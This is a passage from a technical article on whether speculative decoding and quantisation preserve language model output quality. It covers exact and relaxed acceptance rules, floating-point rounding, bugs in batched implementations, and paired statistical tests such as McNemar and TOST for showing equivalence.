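The same argument applies at each later position, given the tokens already chosen, so whole replies also have the right probability. The proof doesn't depend on the drafter's quality, so a bad drafter makes the server slower but doesn't change the distribution of its output.

Suppose there are three possible tokens, A, B and C, with target model probabilities $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and drafter probabilities $q = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. The drafter proposes A too often, so the server accepts A with probability $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. It always accepts B and C. Accepted drafts contribute 0.6 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.1 to C, and the server rejects the draft the other 20% of the time. Only B has a positive $p - q$, so every replacement is a B, which raises B to 0.3 and makes the output distribution exactly $p$.

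The probability of accepting a draft, called the expected acceptance rate, is 0.8. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh applied this measure to quantised models. It equals one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so here it is $\frac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2$. If every draft had an independent 0.8 chance of acceptance, a round with four drafts would yield $1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^4 \approx 3.36$ tokens on average.

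At temperature 0, the full model's top token has probability 1 and the rest have 0, so the server accepts a drafted token only if the full model would have picked it. For other temperatures, or for settings that cut off unlikely tokens, the server adjusts $p$ before applying the rule. The output then follows the adjusted distribution, as it would without a drafter.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, using a drafter with 4 billion. On a summarisation benchmark that measures overlap with reference summaries, Chinchilla scored 0.112 without drafting and 0.114 with it under sampling, and 0.157 and 0.156 under greedy decoding. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it scored 45.1% without drafting and 47.0% with it, a difference of about three problems. Drafting made generation 1.9 to 2.5 times faster. These scores are consistent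 with the theorem, which is much stronger evidence that the method is lossless than a few benchmark results are. Because the exact rule should not affect quality, researchers can also use it as a control to test whether a quality measure gives false alarms.

### Relaxed acceptance

In the example, the server rejects A a quarter of the time even though the full model rates A the most likely token. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this "random rejection", because it depends on a random number and not on whether the token is any good. Each rejection also wastes the work that went into the later drafts. *Judge Decoding* (2025) similarly argues in its subtitle that faster speculative sampling "requires going beyond model alignment". Exact matching is stricter than users need, since they want a correct and useful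 answer and most would not care whether the server wrote "large" or "big".

Matching $p$ is sufficient but not necessary for preserving quality, as the argument says, but the random rejections lower the probability of A from the drafter's 0.8 to the full model's 0.6. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* proposes accepting a draft when $p/q \geq U - \text{tolerance}$, where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and the tolerance depends on how uncertain the full model is. A tolerance of 0.25 would end the rejections of A, and the output would then follow the drafter's distribution.

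With a single draft token at each position, any rule that has a higher acceptance rate than the exact rule must change the output distribution. The probability that a token $x$ is drafted and accepted can't exceed $q(x)$, the probability that the drafter proposes it. If the output is to follow $p$, it can't exceed $p(x)$ either. The overall acceptance rate therefore can't exceed $\sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$, and the exact rule already reaches that limit.

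Leviathan, Kalman and Matias also describe a relaxed rule, lenience, which accepts a draft with probability $\min(1, p/(\ell q))$ for some $\ell$ between 0 and 1. With $\ell = 0.2$, the ratios for A, B and C in the example are 3.75, 15 and 5. All exceed 1, so the server accepts every draft and the output follows $q$. B now appears 10% of the time instead of 30%. A round of four drafts yields 5 tokens instead of 3.36, so a speed benchmark would record a large improvement.

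Other relaxed rules change the distribution differently. Interpolation replaces $p$ with a mixture of $p$ and $q$. Truncation-based rules accept any draft token that is likely enough under the full model. The table shows these rules applied to the same example. In this example, the truncation rule allows tokens with at least a fifth of the top token's probability, which leaves A and B.

| Rule | Output (A, B, C) | Acceptance rate | Tokens per round, four drafts |
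|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Lenience, $\ell = 0.9$ | 0.67, 0.23, 0.10 | 0.87 | 3.83 |
| Interpolation, half and half | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.90 | 4.10 |
| Truncation to A and B | 0.89, 0.11, 0 | 0.90 | 4.10 |
| Lenience, $\ell = 0.2$ | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

With lenience, no token can become more than $1/\ell$ times as likely as it is under the full model. The table, where lenience looks worst, doesn't show the benefit of this limit because the two models roughly agree there. Suppose instead that the drafter gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.5 and the full model gives it 0.001. Lenience with $\ell = 0.2$ would produce the wrong digit at most 0.5% of the time, compared with about 25% for half-and-half interpolation.

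*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) used the programming benchmark MBPP+ to test whether this cap is what preserves quality. Interpolation with the cap solved 75 to 76% of problems at every setting, about the same as exact verification. A version with lenience's other adjustment but no cap solved only 50 to 66%. The cap also removed most of the extra speed, since the capped version accepted about 5.6 tokens per step and the uncapped one accepted between 6 and 9.

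The same paper found that earlier work had compared truncation-based rules with the wrong baseline. Cutting off unlikely tokens can improve accuracy even without a drafter, so a fair comparison applies the same cut-off to the full model. On the MATH benchmark, with a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion weights, a truncation-based rule called SpecCascade scored 76.2%, while exact verification scored 73.2% without the cut-off and 76.9% with it. Another rule, typical acceptance, scored 69.8% against 76.1% for its matched baseline, but generated about 16% more tokens per second.

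SpecCascade's loss against the matched baseline also grew with difficulty, from 0.4 points on grade-school maths (GSM8K) to 6.7 on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. A year's AIME set has only 30 questions, so 6.7 points is two questions, and confirming the trend would take more data.

Judge decoding trains a small classifier to decide which of the draft tokens that the exact rule might reject are good enough to keep. This comes closest to what its proponents ask for, because the decision depends on the token's usefulness. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* found that one such judge, AutoJudge, beat exact verification on MATH over a wide range of settings. The result depended heavily on the judge's training data. A judge trained on nine parts maths to one part code averaged 83.1% on MATH and 76.7% on MBPP+. With the proportions reversed, the averages fell to 64.5% and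 57.9%, even though MBPP+ is a coding test. The worse judge accepted more tokens per step on both tests, so an operator who compared the judges by speed would pick the less accurate one.

*Acceptance Is Not Speed* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison, testing five relaxed rules that need no training on twelve pairs of full model and drafter. At each rule's loosest setting, a round yielded 1.34 times as many tokens on average as under the exact rule, and accuracy fell by two points or more in 198 of 300 comparisons. The average loss was 14 to 21 points for the three most aggressive rules, 3 points for a fourth and half a point for the last. Losses were largest on code. In one of the worst cases, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion weights fell from 58% to 2% on a programming benchmark while needing fewer than half as many passes.

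They also recorded which tokens the relaxed rules let through. With GPT-OSS-20B as the full model, draft tokens that both rules accepted had a median probability of 0.78 to 0.93 under that model. For four of the five rules, the draft tokens that only the relaxed rule accepted had a median of 0.01 to 0.09. Some of these could still be harmless synonyms, since a good word can have a low probability when there are many good choices, but the accuracy results suggest that many were not.

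The rule that lost only half a point was a version of SpecCascade. Wang and colleagues compared it with a full model that had no cut-off, so the same baseline effect may partly explain its small loss. They used their own implementations of all five rules, and the loosest settings are a severe test. But tighter settings offered little benefit. On the two pairs they studied most closely, only 29 of 50 combinations of rule and benchmark had a tested setting within two points of the exact rule's accuracy, and the best such setting typically saved about 4% of the full model's passes.

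Relaxed acceptance is therefore a lossy optimisation, and operators need to test it as they would quantisation. They are unlikely to turn it on by accident in vLLM, because version 0.26.0 offered no relaxed rule and Wang and colleagues had to modify it to add one.

### Why the text can change at temperature zero

Even at temperature 0, where nothing is random, the exact rule often fails to reproduce the full model's text word for word, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added. BF16, the 16-bit format in which most models run, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the two 1s are added first, they make 2, and 256 plus 2 is 258. Chips usually keep running totals in 32 bits, which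 makes these errors much smaller, but they still round the results to 16 bits before the next operation.

A model's scores come from sums over thousands of products. To compute them quickly, the software splits each sum among many parallel units and then adds up the partial results. The fastest split depends on how many tokens the chip is processing in that step. When another user's request joins the batch, the software may split the sums differently, which changes the order of the additions and the last digits of the scores. Speculative decoding has this effect even with a single user, because the full model checks several positions at once instead of computing one. When the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, these small changes are enough to alter which one the model outputs.

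In 2023, Chen and colleagues claimed only that speculative decoding preserves the full model's distribution "within hardware numerics". They warned that one changed token could make two greedily decoded replies diverge completely.

*Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, September 2026) tested Orthrus, a system that adds a drafting component to Qwen3-1.7B and uses the original model to check the drafts. Orthrus's developers describe it as strictly lossless. The study gave it 1,190 prompts from 12 domains, with greedy decoding and replies of up to 128 tokens, and counted how many replies matched ordinary decoding token for token.

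| Number format | Significant binary digits | Replies that matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 45% |
| FP16 | 11 | 87% |
| FP32 | 24 | 100% |

A second version of Orthrus, which they trained themselves, gave nearly the same results. The FP32 row is the most informative because an error in the acceptance rule or the cache would not normally go away at higher numerical precision. The mismatches in the other formats therefore almost certainly come from rounding.

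The match rate varied widely with the kind of text. In BF16, 88% of English grammar corrections matched, but only 12% of stories and 11% of English poems did. Replies that diverged had a higher perplexity under the original model, so they presumably contained more near ties. In one grammar correction, ordinary decoding kept the phrase "create damage", while Orthrus happened to write "cause damage", which is better English.

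Koziev and colleagues found no systematic loss on maths, coding and instruction-following benchmarks. On GSM8K in BF16, ordinary decoding scored 40.0% and the two versions of Orthrus scored 42.4% and 41.5%. In FP16, ordinary decoding scored 42.6% and the Orthrus versions scored 42.3% and 41.7%. Switching from BF16 to FP16 changed the ordinary decoding score by 2.6 points, more than drafting did in either format. The standard errors were about 1.4 points on GSM8K and nearly 4 on HumanEval, so these tests can rule out a large loss but not a small one.

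Koziev and colleagues tested one small model on short replies. If every reply had run to 128 tokens and every token was equally likely to diverge, a 45% match rate would mean each token had about a 0.6% chance of diverging, and a 1,000-token reply would match only about 0.2% of the time. They also didn't test long reasoning or tool use, where a changed word could lead a model to call a different tool, which matters to an operator who needs repeatable behaviour.

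### When the code is wrong

Rounding leaves the output about as good as before, but an error in the code can ruin it without slowing the server. Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, audited several implementations that combine speculative decoding with batching. The reported throughput of two published research systems, BSP and DSD, was competitive. But under greedy decoding, across three model families, BSP's replies matched ordinary decoding exactly in 0.2 to 3.5% of cases and DSD's in 0 to 0.2%. Given "The weather today is", the unmodified model continued "not as bad as it was yesterday". BSP repeated the word "not", and DSD produced markers for unknown words followed by an unrelated phrase.

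Batching makes speculative decoding harder to program because the number of accepted draft tokens varies between requests. In a single round, one request may gain four draft tokens and another none. Many implementations store the batch as a rectangular table, so they have to pad the shorter rows after every round. Each token's position number, its entry in the KV cache and the mask that marks padding must stay aligned. If they don't, the model reads tokens at the wrong positions or reads tokens that the server has already rejected.

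Both systems had errors of this kind, as well as faults that affected a single request. DSD took the extra token at the end of a round from the drafter instead of the full model, which directly violates a condition of the proof. BSP left rejected tokens in the cache and miscounted positions.

Keeping the table aligned took up to about 40% of the running time in the auditors' corrected version, and the share grew with the batch size. A system that skips some of this work will therefore look faster in a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the damage may not show up in ROUGE, a common score for word overlap with a reference text, because repetitive text can still score reasonably well. Their corrected versions matched ordinary decoding in 90.8 to 97.3% of cases. One of them, which groups requests of equal length so that they need no padding, reached three times the throughput at a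 batch size of 8.

BSP and DSD are research code. The main production servers, including vLLM and SGLang, avoid the padding problem by storing requests of different lengths end to end in one block of memory. They still have to remove rejected tokens from the cache and keep the position numbers right.

### Telling rounding from corruption

A mismatch with ordinary decoding could come from either cause, so a match rate means little without control runs. The first control batches requests without drafting, to show how much the text changes from rounding alone. The second removes the rounding differences to see whether the mismatches disappear. The Orthrus study did this with FP32, but FP32 doubles the memory that a 16-bit model needs. Batch-invariant kernels are more practical. They add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so other users' requests can't affect the result. They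 are usually somewhat slower, since the software can no longer choose the fastest way to split the work for each batch.

Zhang and colleagues ran both controls in vLLM with Qwen3-4B, a 0.6-billion-weight drafter, greedy decoding and 80 prompts. The table shows how many replies were identical to those from ordinary decoding, run one request at a time.

| Chip | Batch-invariant kernels | No drafting, batched | Drafting, one request at a time | Drafting, batched |
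|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | on | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| H100 | off | 66 | 80 | 62 |
| A100 | on | 62 | 58 | 56 |
| A100 | off | 58 | 61 | 63 |

On the H100 with the kernels off, batching alone changed 14 of 80 replies, and batching with drafting changed 18. Someone who ran only the drafted version might have blamed all 18 changes on speculative decoding. With the kernels on, every reply matched, which is good evidence that vLLM's drafting code was correct for this model and these prompts.

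The A100 results are less conclusive. Turning on the kernels made no clear difference on that chip, where Zhang and colleagues treat them as unavailable. Drafting changed about as many replies as ordinary batching did, as one would expect from rounding. But without a run in which every reply matches, a rare fault could go unnoticed.

It also helps to look at where the replies first differ. Zhang and colleagues measured partial match, the share of a reply that comes before the first difference. For DSD it was at most 8%, which suggests a fault that takes effect almost immediately, such as wrong position numbers. For BSP it reached 40%, because the reply began correctly and then deteriorated as errors built up in the cache. Ordinary batching of Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, had an exact match rate of only 53.8% but a partial match of 98.2%. A test that required, say, 90% exact matches would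 have failed a server that was working normally.

The score gap between the top two tokens at the first difference can also help separate rounding from a fault. Rounding should change a token only at a near tie, as *Vega-Fafnir* found. If a server often picks a different token where the full model strongly preferred one, the operator should suspect a fault.

It can be hard to tell whether divergence comes from rounding or from a fault. When Zhang and colleagues tested SGLang with a drafter from the EAGLE family, turning on SGLang's deterministic mode raised the exact match rate on Vicuna-7B from 69.8% to 85.0%. They conclude that most of the divergence came from rounding. On Qwen3-8B, the same change raised the rate only from 47.7% to 50.6%. The remaining divergence could come from rounding that the deterministic mode doesn't control or from a fault, and this test can't distinguish between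 them.

Greedy tests also leave part of the algorithm unchecked. At temperature 0, the server replaces a rejected draft token with the full model's top token, so an error in how it samples replacements has no effect. For example, a programmer might draw replacements from $p$ instead of from the positive part of $p - q$. In the three-token example, this changes the output distribution to $(0.72, 0.16, 0.12)$, and B appears about half as often as it should. Greedy tests would also miss the error if the drafter always proposed its most likely token, A, while the server still used $q(A) = 0.8$ in the acceptance rule. The output distribution would then be $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$, and C would never appear.

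An operator can catch such errors by fixing the context, sampling the token at the next drafted position many times, and using a statistical test to compare the token frequencies with the full model's probabilities. Programmers can also test the acceptance code on small made-up distributions whose correct output they can work out by hand. Wang and colleagues included such tests with each of their modifications to vLLM.

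## How many test questions does it take to show that nothing was lost?

Nearly equal benchmark scores, the usual evidence that an optimisation is harmless, are weak evidence unless the test is large. In published comparisons, compressing a model typically changes about 12% of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At that rate, it takes roughly 1,900 to 2,600 questions to show that accuracy is within 2 percentage points of the reference model's, and four times as many to show that it is within 1 point.

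### Equal scores can hide changed answers

An accuracy score counts right answers but doesn't record which questions they were for. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) define a "flip" as an answer that changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when a model is compressed. They tested six ways of quantising models, mostly from the Llama 2 and Yi families, on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the 16-bit score, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ produced almost no flips. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't count as flips, and including them would have raised the figures on multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40%.

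The flips nearly cancel because wrong answers change more often than right ones, which largely makes up for the changed answers that are still wrong. A model's wrong answers usually have a smaller lead over the runner-up, so noise changes them more easily. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, quantising Llama-2-70B to 4 bits with AWQ changed 3.8% of its right answers and 9.5% of its wrong ones. If the original model got 600 right and 400 wrong on a 1,000-question test, 23 right answers and 38 wrong ones would change at those rates. The correct option is often the runner-up, so suppose half of the 38 became right. The model would then lose 23 right answers and gain 19, and its accuracy would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

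Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the relationship as a formula. If $V$ of $N$ questions flip and a share $f$ of those flips are improvements, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{V(2f - 1)}{N}$$

When $f$ is one half, accuracy stays the same however large $V$ is. Only the models' scores limit how large $V$ can be. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that two models that each score 60% on a test can both be right on as few as 20% of the questions.

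Real models come nowhere near that extreme, but some flips are normal. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected published question-by-question results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model with a task. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion weights. The median flip rate was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy, which was 2.2 points. In 145 pairings the compressed model had exactly the same score as the original, but 128 of those pairings still contained flips. In the most extreme of them, a 7-billion-weight model went from right to wrong on 34 of 198 geography questions and from wrong to right on another 34.

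Most of this evidence is old, since 1,398 of the pairings are community quantisations of 2023-era models. The other 309 are Red Hat's versions of Llama 3.1, where the median flip rate was only 4.8%. The ratio of five also depends on the length of the test. If flips are equally likely in both directions, 100 flips typically leave an imbalance of about 10, and 10,000 flips about 100. A longer test therefore gives a higher ratio, and most of Singh's pairings are single MMLU subjects, which average about 250 questions.

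*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) used a much larger test of 31,275 questions on Clef, a Cloudflare model with 27 billion weights that picks one option from a fixed list. A 4-bit version changed 1,000 answers: 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. The net loss was six questions, or 0.02 percentage points. The improvements almost make up for the losses if an operator cares only about average accuracy, but they don't help a customer whose request used to reach the right department and now goes to the wrong one.

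Flips also occur without any optimisation. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on 25,282 questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the questions flipped between runs. Changing the serving software, the number of GPUs or the type of chip flipped 2.4 to 2.8% of the questions through rounding differences alone. None of these changes lowered accuracy significantly.

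They also found that the flip rate is a poor indicator of lost accuracy. A version with FP8 weights and activations flipped 8.7% of questions and scored 0.04 points higher than the reference model. A version with an FP8 KV cache flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. A rule that rejected any model with more than 5% flips would have rejected both. The two versions differ in whether more answers flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

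### Testing whether the flips lean one way

To find out, an operator needs both models' results on every question. Suppose an operator runs both on the 1,319 grade-school maths questions of GSM8K and gets these counts:

| | Optimised model right | Optimised model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model right** | 1,005 | 50 |
| **Reference model wrong** | 30 | 234 |

The reference model scores 1,055 out of 1,319, or 80.0%, and the optimised model scores 1,035, or 78.5%. The models were both right or both wrong on 1,239 questions, so only the other 80, the flips, are evidence of which model is better.

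If the optimisation had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact one-sided McNemar test calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least this bad. With $b$ flips from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right,

$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The probability $p$ of getting 50 or more heads in 80 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.02, so the 1.5-point drop is significant evidence of a loss by the usual 5% standard.

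The two runs aren't independent samples, because both models find mostly the same questions hard. The paired standard error of the difference, which accounts for this, is about $\sqrt{0.061/1319}$, or 0.68 points, where 0.061 is the flip rate. Someone who saw only the two scores, about 80% each, and treated the runs as independent would get a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2/1319}$, or 1.6 points. The drop would then be about one standard error, with a $p$ of about 0.17, and would look like noise.

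Common evaluation software reports a separate standard error for each score, which makes it easy to treat the two runs as independent by mistake. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, at 50% accuracy and a 10% flip rate, doing so overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. In their own tests, pairing detected the 0.79-point loss from the FP8 cache with a $p$ of about 0.00002. The same test can also help find software bugs. A 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7% in vLLM, against 57.2% for the reference model. A spot check in another serving program showed a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug in vLLM rather than to the quantisation.

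Pairing works only if both models received the same questions in the same form. For 36 of the model pairs Singh originally considered, the public leaderboard's records for the two models had no questions in common, and nobody could have known this from the scores.

### Why finding no loss doesn't show equivalence

A McNemar test can miss a real loss when there are too few questions. With 200 questions, 8 flips for the worse and 5 for the better, accuracy again falls by 1.5 points, but $p$ is 0.29. The result is compatible with no loss and with a loss of 4 points. "Not significant" therefore does not mean "equivalent", because asking fewer questions makes a non-significant result more likely even when the model is damaged.

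An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The operator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be immaterial, and then tests two hypotheses: that the optimised model is worse by at least the margin, and that it is better by at least the margin. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the models are equivalent within the margin. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST. In practice, it amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. For an observed difference $d$ and flip rate $r$ on $n$ questions, that interval is approximately

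$$d \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{r - d^2}{n}}$$

In the GSM8K example, the interval for the loss runs from 0.4 to 2.6 points. The upper end is beyond 2, so the optimised model doesn't pass at a 2-point margin. It would pass at a 3-point margin, even though the McNemar test found a significant loss. Those results are consistent, because a loss can be real and still be too small to matter. The two tests can come out in any of four combinations:

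| Questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss, points | 90% interval | Loss detected? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,319 | 50 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.4 to 2.6 | yes | no |
| 1,319 | 40 | 40 | 0.0 | −1.1 to 1.1 | no | yes |
| 200 | 8 | 5 | 1.5 | −1.5 to 4.5 | no | no |
| 13,190 | 450 | 350 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.1 | yes | yes |

The third row, where the data are inconclusive, is the most common case in the public record. At a 2-point margin, 4.9% of the community pairings that Singh collected passed the equivalence test, 26.5% showed a significant difference and 69% were undecided. For Red Hat's models, 17.2% passed, 6.1% showed a difference and 78% were undecided. These figures look worse than they would in a test on the whole MMLU exam, because the exam was split into its 57 subjects.

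Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the results, because a wide enough margin makes almost anything equivalent. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors, compared 15 pairs of conditions and found only three equivalent within a margin of 5 points, but all 15 equivalent within 10. Evaluators also have to justify the margin they choose. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point rating scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that.

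It helps to compare an accuracy margin with the points lost by switching to a smaller model. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that the full-precision Clef scored 83.7% on their 31,275 questions, while the 9-billion-weight model in the same family, a third of its size, scored 82.2%. A 2-point margin, which Singh used throughout, would treat that 1.5-point gap as immaterial. Many operators would want a tighter margin.

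### How many questions an equivalence test needs

Singh gives a planning formula for the number of questions:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times \text{flip rate}}{\text{margin}^2}$$

The 1.645 sets a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model whose true difference is exactly at the margin. The 0.842 is meant to give a truly equivalent model an 80% chance of passing. With a flip rate of 12% and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives $6.18 \times 0.12/0.02^2$, or 1,855 questions. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 7,420 questions. Ignoring the pairing would raise the requirement for a 2-point margin to 7,722.

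The formula gives somewhat too few questions because the model has to pass two tests, and 0.842 gives it an 80% chance of passing each one, not both. When the true difference is zero, each test fails 20% of the time and the two never fail at the same time, so the model passes both only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the chance of passing both to 80% and the requirement to about 2,570 questions. An operator who wouldn't mind an improvement can check only that any loss is smaller than the margin. This is called a non-inferiority test, and 1,855 questions are enough for it.

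The table uses the median flip rates in Singh's collection and a 2-point margin. The last column applies the correction.

| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Questions to rule out a loss | Questions to show equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
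| All 1,707 pairings | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because the number depends on how often answers flip. The flip rate also varies a lot within a benchmark. For GSM8K, the middle half of the pairings had rates from 4% to 20%, so ruling out a loss takes from 619 to 3,068 questions. It's safer to measure the flip rate on a few hundred questions with the actual pair of models than to rely on the table. The table's figures also come from earlier models and methods, and a good 8-bit version of a current model may flip far fewer answers.

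The formula also assumes that the true difference is zero. If the optimised model is really 1 point worse, a 2-point margin leaves only 1 point of room, and at a 12% flip rate the model needs about 7,400 questions for an 80% chance of passing. If it is 2 points worse, it should fail, and adding questions will make it fail more reliably. In the GSM8K example, the flip rate was 6.1%, for which the corrected formula gives about 1,300 questions. The test had 1,319, which was enough, so the model failed because it appeared to have lost accuracy.

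Many popular benchmarks are far too small to support a 2-point margin. At a 12% flip rate, the 164 problems of HumanEval could support a margin of about 8 points, and the 30 questions in one year's AIME could support a margin of more than 18 points. Operators with too few questions can add more, or set a wider margin before testing and state that they did so. Otherwise, they should report the difference with its interval and not call the models equivalent.

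### What published claims leave out

Singh also audited sixteen claims, from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model was as good as its original. Singh fixed the rules for including claims before computing any verdicts. None of the claims stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave numbers that came from the evaluation itself. None came with question-by-question results for the tasks it was about, though three came with such results for other tasks.

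The claims did better on test size. Five gave too little information to assess or used a score that isn't simply right or wrong. Ten of the other eleven had enough questions for a 2-point margin across the whole range of flip rates that Singh considered. The original GPTQ paper had 1,838 questions and needed an estimated 2,010, though it would have had enough at a slightly lower flip rate. If an 80% chance of passing both tests is also required, the ten still have enough questions, but the GPTQ paper has too few at every flip rate in the range. The audit therefore found little sign that these evaluations were too small. But having enough questions doesn't guarantee a pass, and outsiders can't run the test without the question-level results.

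The audit has weaknesses. None of the sources reported a flip rate, so Singh estimated each one from the most similar pairings in the collection. For two claims about pruning, which deletes weights, Singh used flip rates from 4-bit quantised models. Singh also added up the questions across each claim's benchmarks, so a claim with 42,701 questions easily meets the requirement even if some of its benchmarks are too small to support a claim by themselves.

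The number of claims Singh classed as too small went from one to five, then to four and back to one, as the interpretation of the margin rule changed. Singh discloses each step, but no second person checked the classifications. Sixteen claims are also too few to show how common these omissions are in the field.

### Variation that more questions can't remove

A large test measures one quantised model precisely, but it doesn't show how the quantisation method would perform if someone applied it again. Singh tested how much the draw of calibration text matters for GPTQ and AWQ, using each method to quantise four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights to 4 bits. This was repeated with five different draws of 128 passages from the same collection of web text, and both methods used the same passages each time. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark (MMLU or GSM8K), the better method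 changed with the draw.

The MMLU results are more convincing than the GSM8K results. With 14,042 questions, sampling noise on MMLU was small, yet on Llama-3.1-8B GPTQ trailed AWQ by 4.7 points with one draw and led by 1.8 points with another. Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where Singh used only 1,000 questions. In those three cases, the average gap between the methods was about the size of the sampling error or smaller, so a change of winner isn't surprising. Averaging over the five draws gave a stable ranking in six of the eight combinations.

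An operator who plans to deploy one quantised model can test that model and ignore the other draws of calibration text. Someone who wants to claim that one method is better than another needs several draws. The models in this experiment are small by current standards.

Restarting a server can also change the results. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the same NVFP4 version of Clef three times in vLLM and asked it the same 2,400 questions each time. One pair of runs differed on 4 answers and the other two pairs on 22 each, so a single repeat can misrepresent the noise. Quantisation itself changed 136 answers. In llama.cpp, another serving program, restarting the 16-bit model changed nothing. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend several repeats of the quantised model, with the reference model running in the same serving program.

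Sampling adds further variation when the model runs at a temperature above 0, as many reasoning models do. The model may then get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose question $i$ has probability $p_i$ of a right answer from the reference model and $r_i$ from the optimised one. With $k$ attempts per model on each of $n$ questions, the variance of the measured difference is

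$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(r_i - p_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)} + \overline{r_i(1-r_i)}}{k}\right]$$

where the bars mean averages over questions. The second term shrinks with more attempts. If both averages are 0.15 and the optimisation changes no question's probability, the standard error on 30 questions falls from 10 points with one attempt to 2.5 points with 16. The first term, which reflects how unevenly the optimisation affects different questions, shrinks only with more questions. Sixteen attempts at 30 questions are therefore not the same as 480 questions. The operator should average the attempts on each question first and then compare those averages. Singh notes that the equivalence test still works for such averages if the variance of the per-question differences replaces the flip rate.

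Repeated sampling can also help shorten a test. Kübler and colleagues ran the reference Llama-3.1-8B ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Nearly half of the questions came out the same way every time. The remaining questions contained 86% of the flips that a 4-bit version caused and 89% of those from an FP8 cache. Questions that never flip take time to run but add no evidence, so the smaller test detects a loss almost as well.

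The margin has to change with the size of the test. Removing half of the questions, if their answers would never have flipped, turns a 2-point difference on the full test into a 4-point difference on the smaller one. The shortcut also assumes that an optimisation changes answers to the same questions as random sampling does. A software fault might affect questions that the reference model always gets right, so it is sensible to run the full set at least once before deployment.

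### Combining several benchmarks

If nothing has changed and the tasks are independent, an operator who tests 20 tasks separately at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the results into one decision. The pooled test adds up the flips from all tasks and works best when the loss is spread across them. The max-drop test takes the task with the strongest evidence of a loss and uses simulation to estimate how often chance alone would produce evidence that strong. Fisher's method combines the tasks' separate $p$ values and is a compromise between the other two tests.

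The choice of test can change the result. For an 8B Llama with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the pooled $p$ was 0.21, but the max-drop $p$ was 0.014, which suggests a loss concentrated in one task. They propose flagging a loss if any of the three $p$ values is below 5%, and acknowledge that this could allow a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. Their smallest reported detection, a 0.29-point loss from an FP8 cache on a 70B model, depends on that lenient rule. Its three $p$ values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, all above the 0.017 threshold that would keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The loss would be significant if they had chosen in advance to use only the pooled test.

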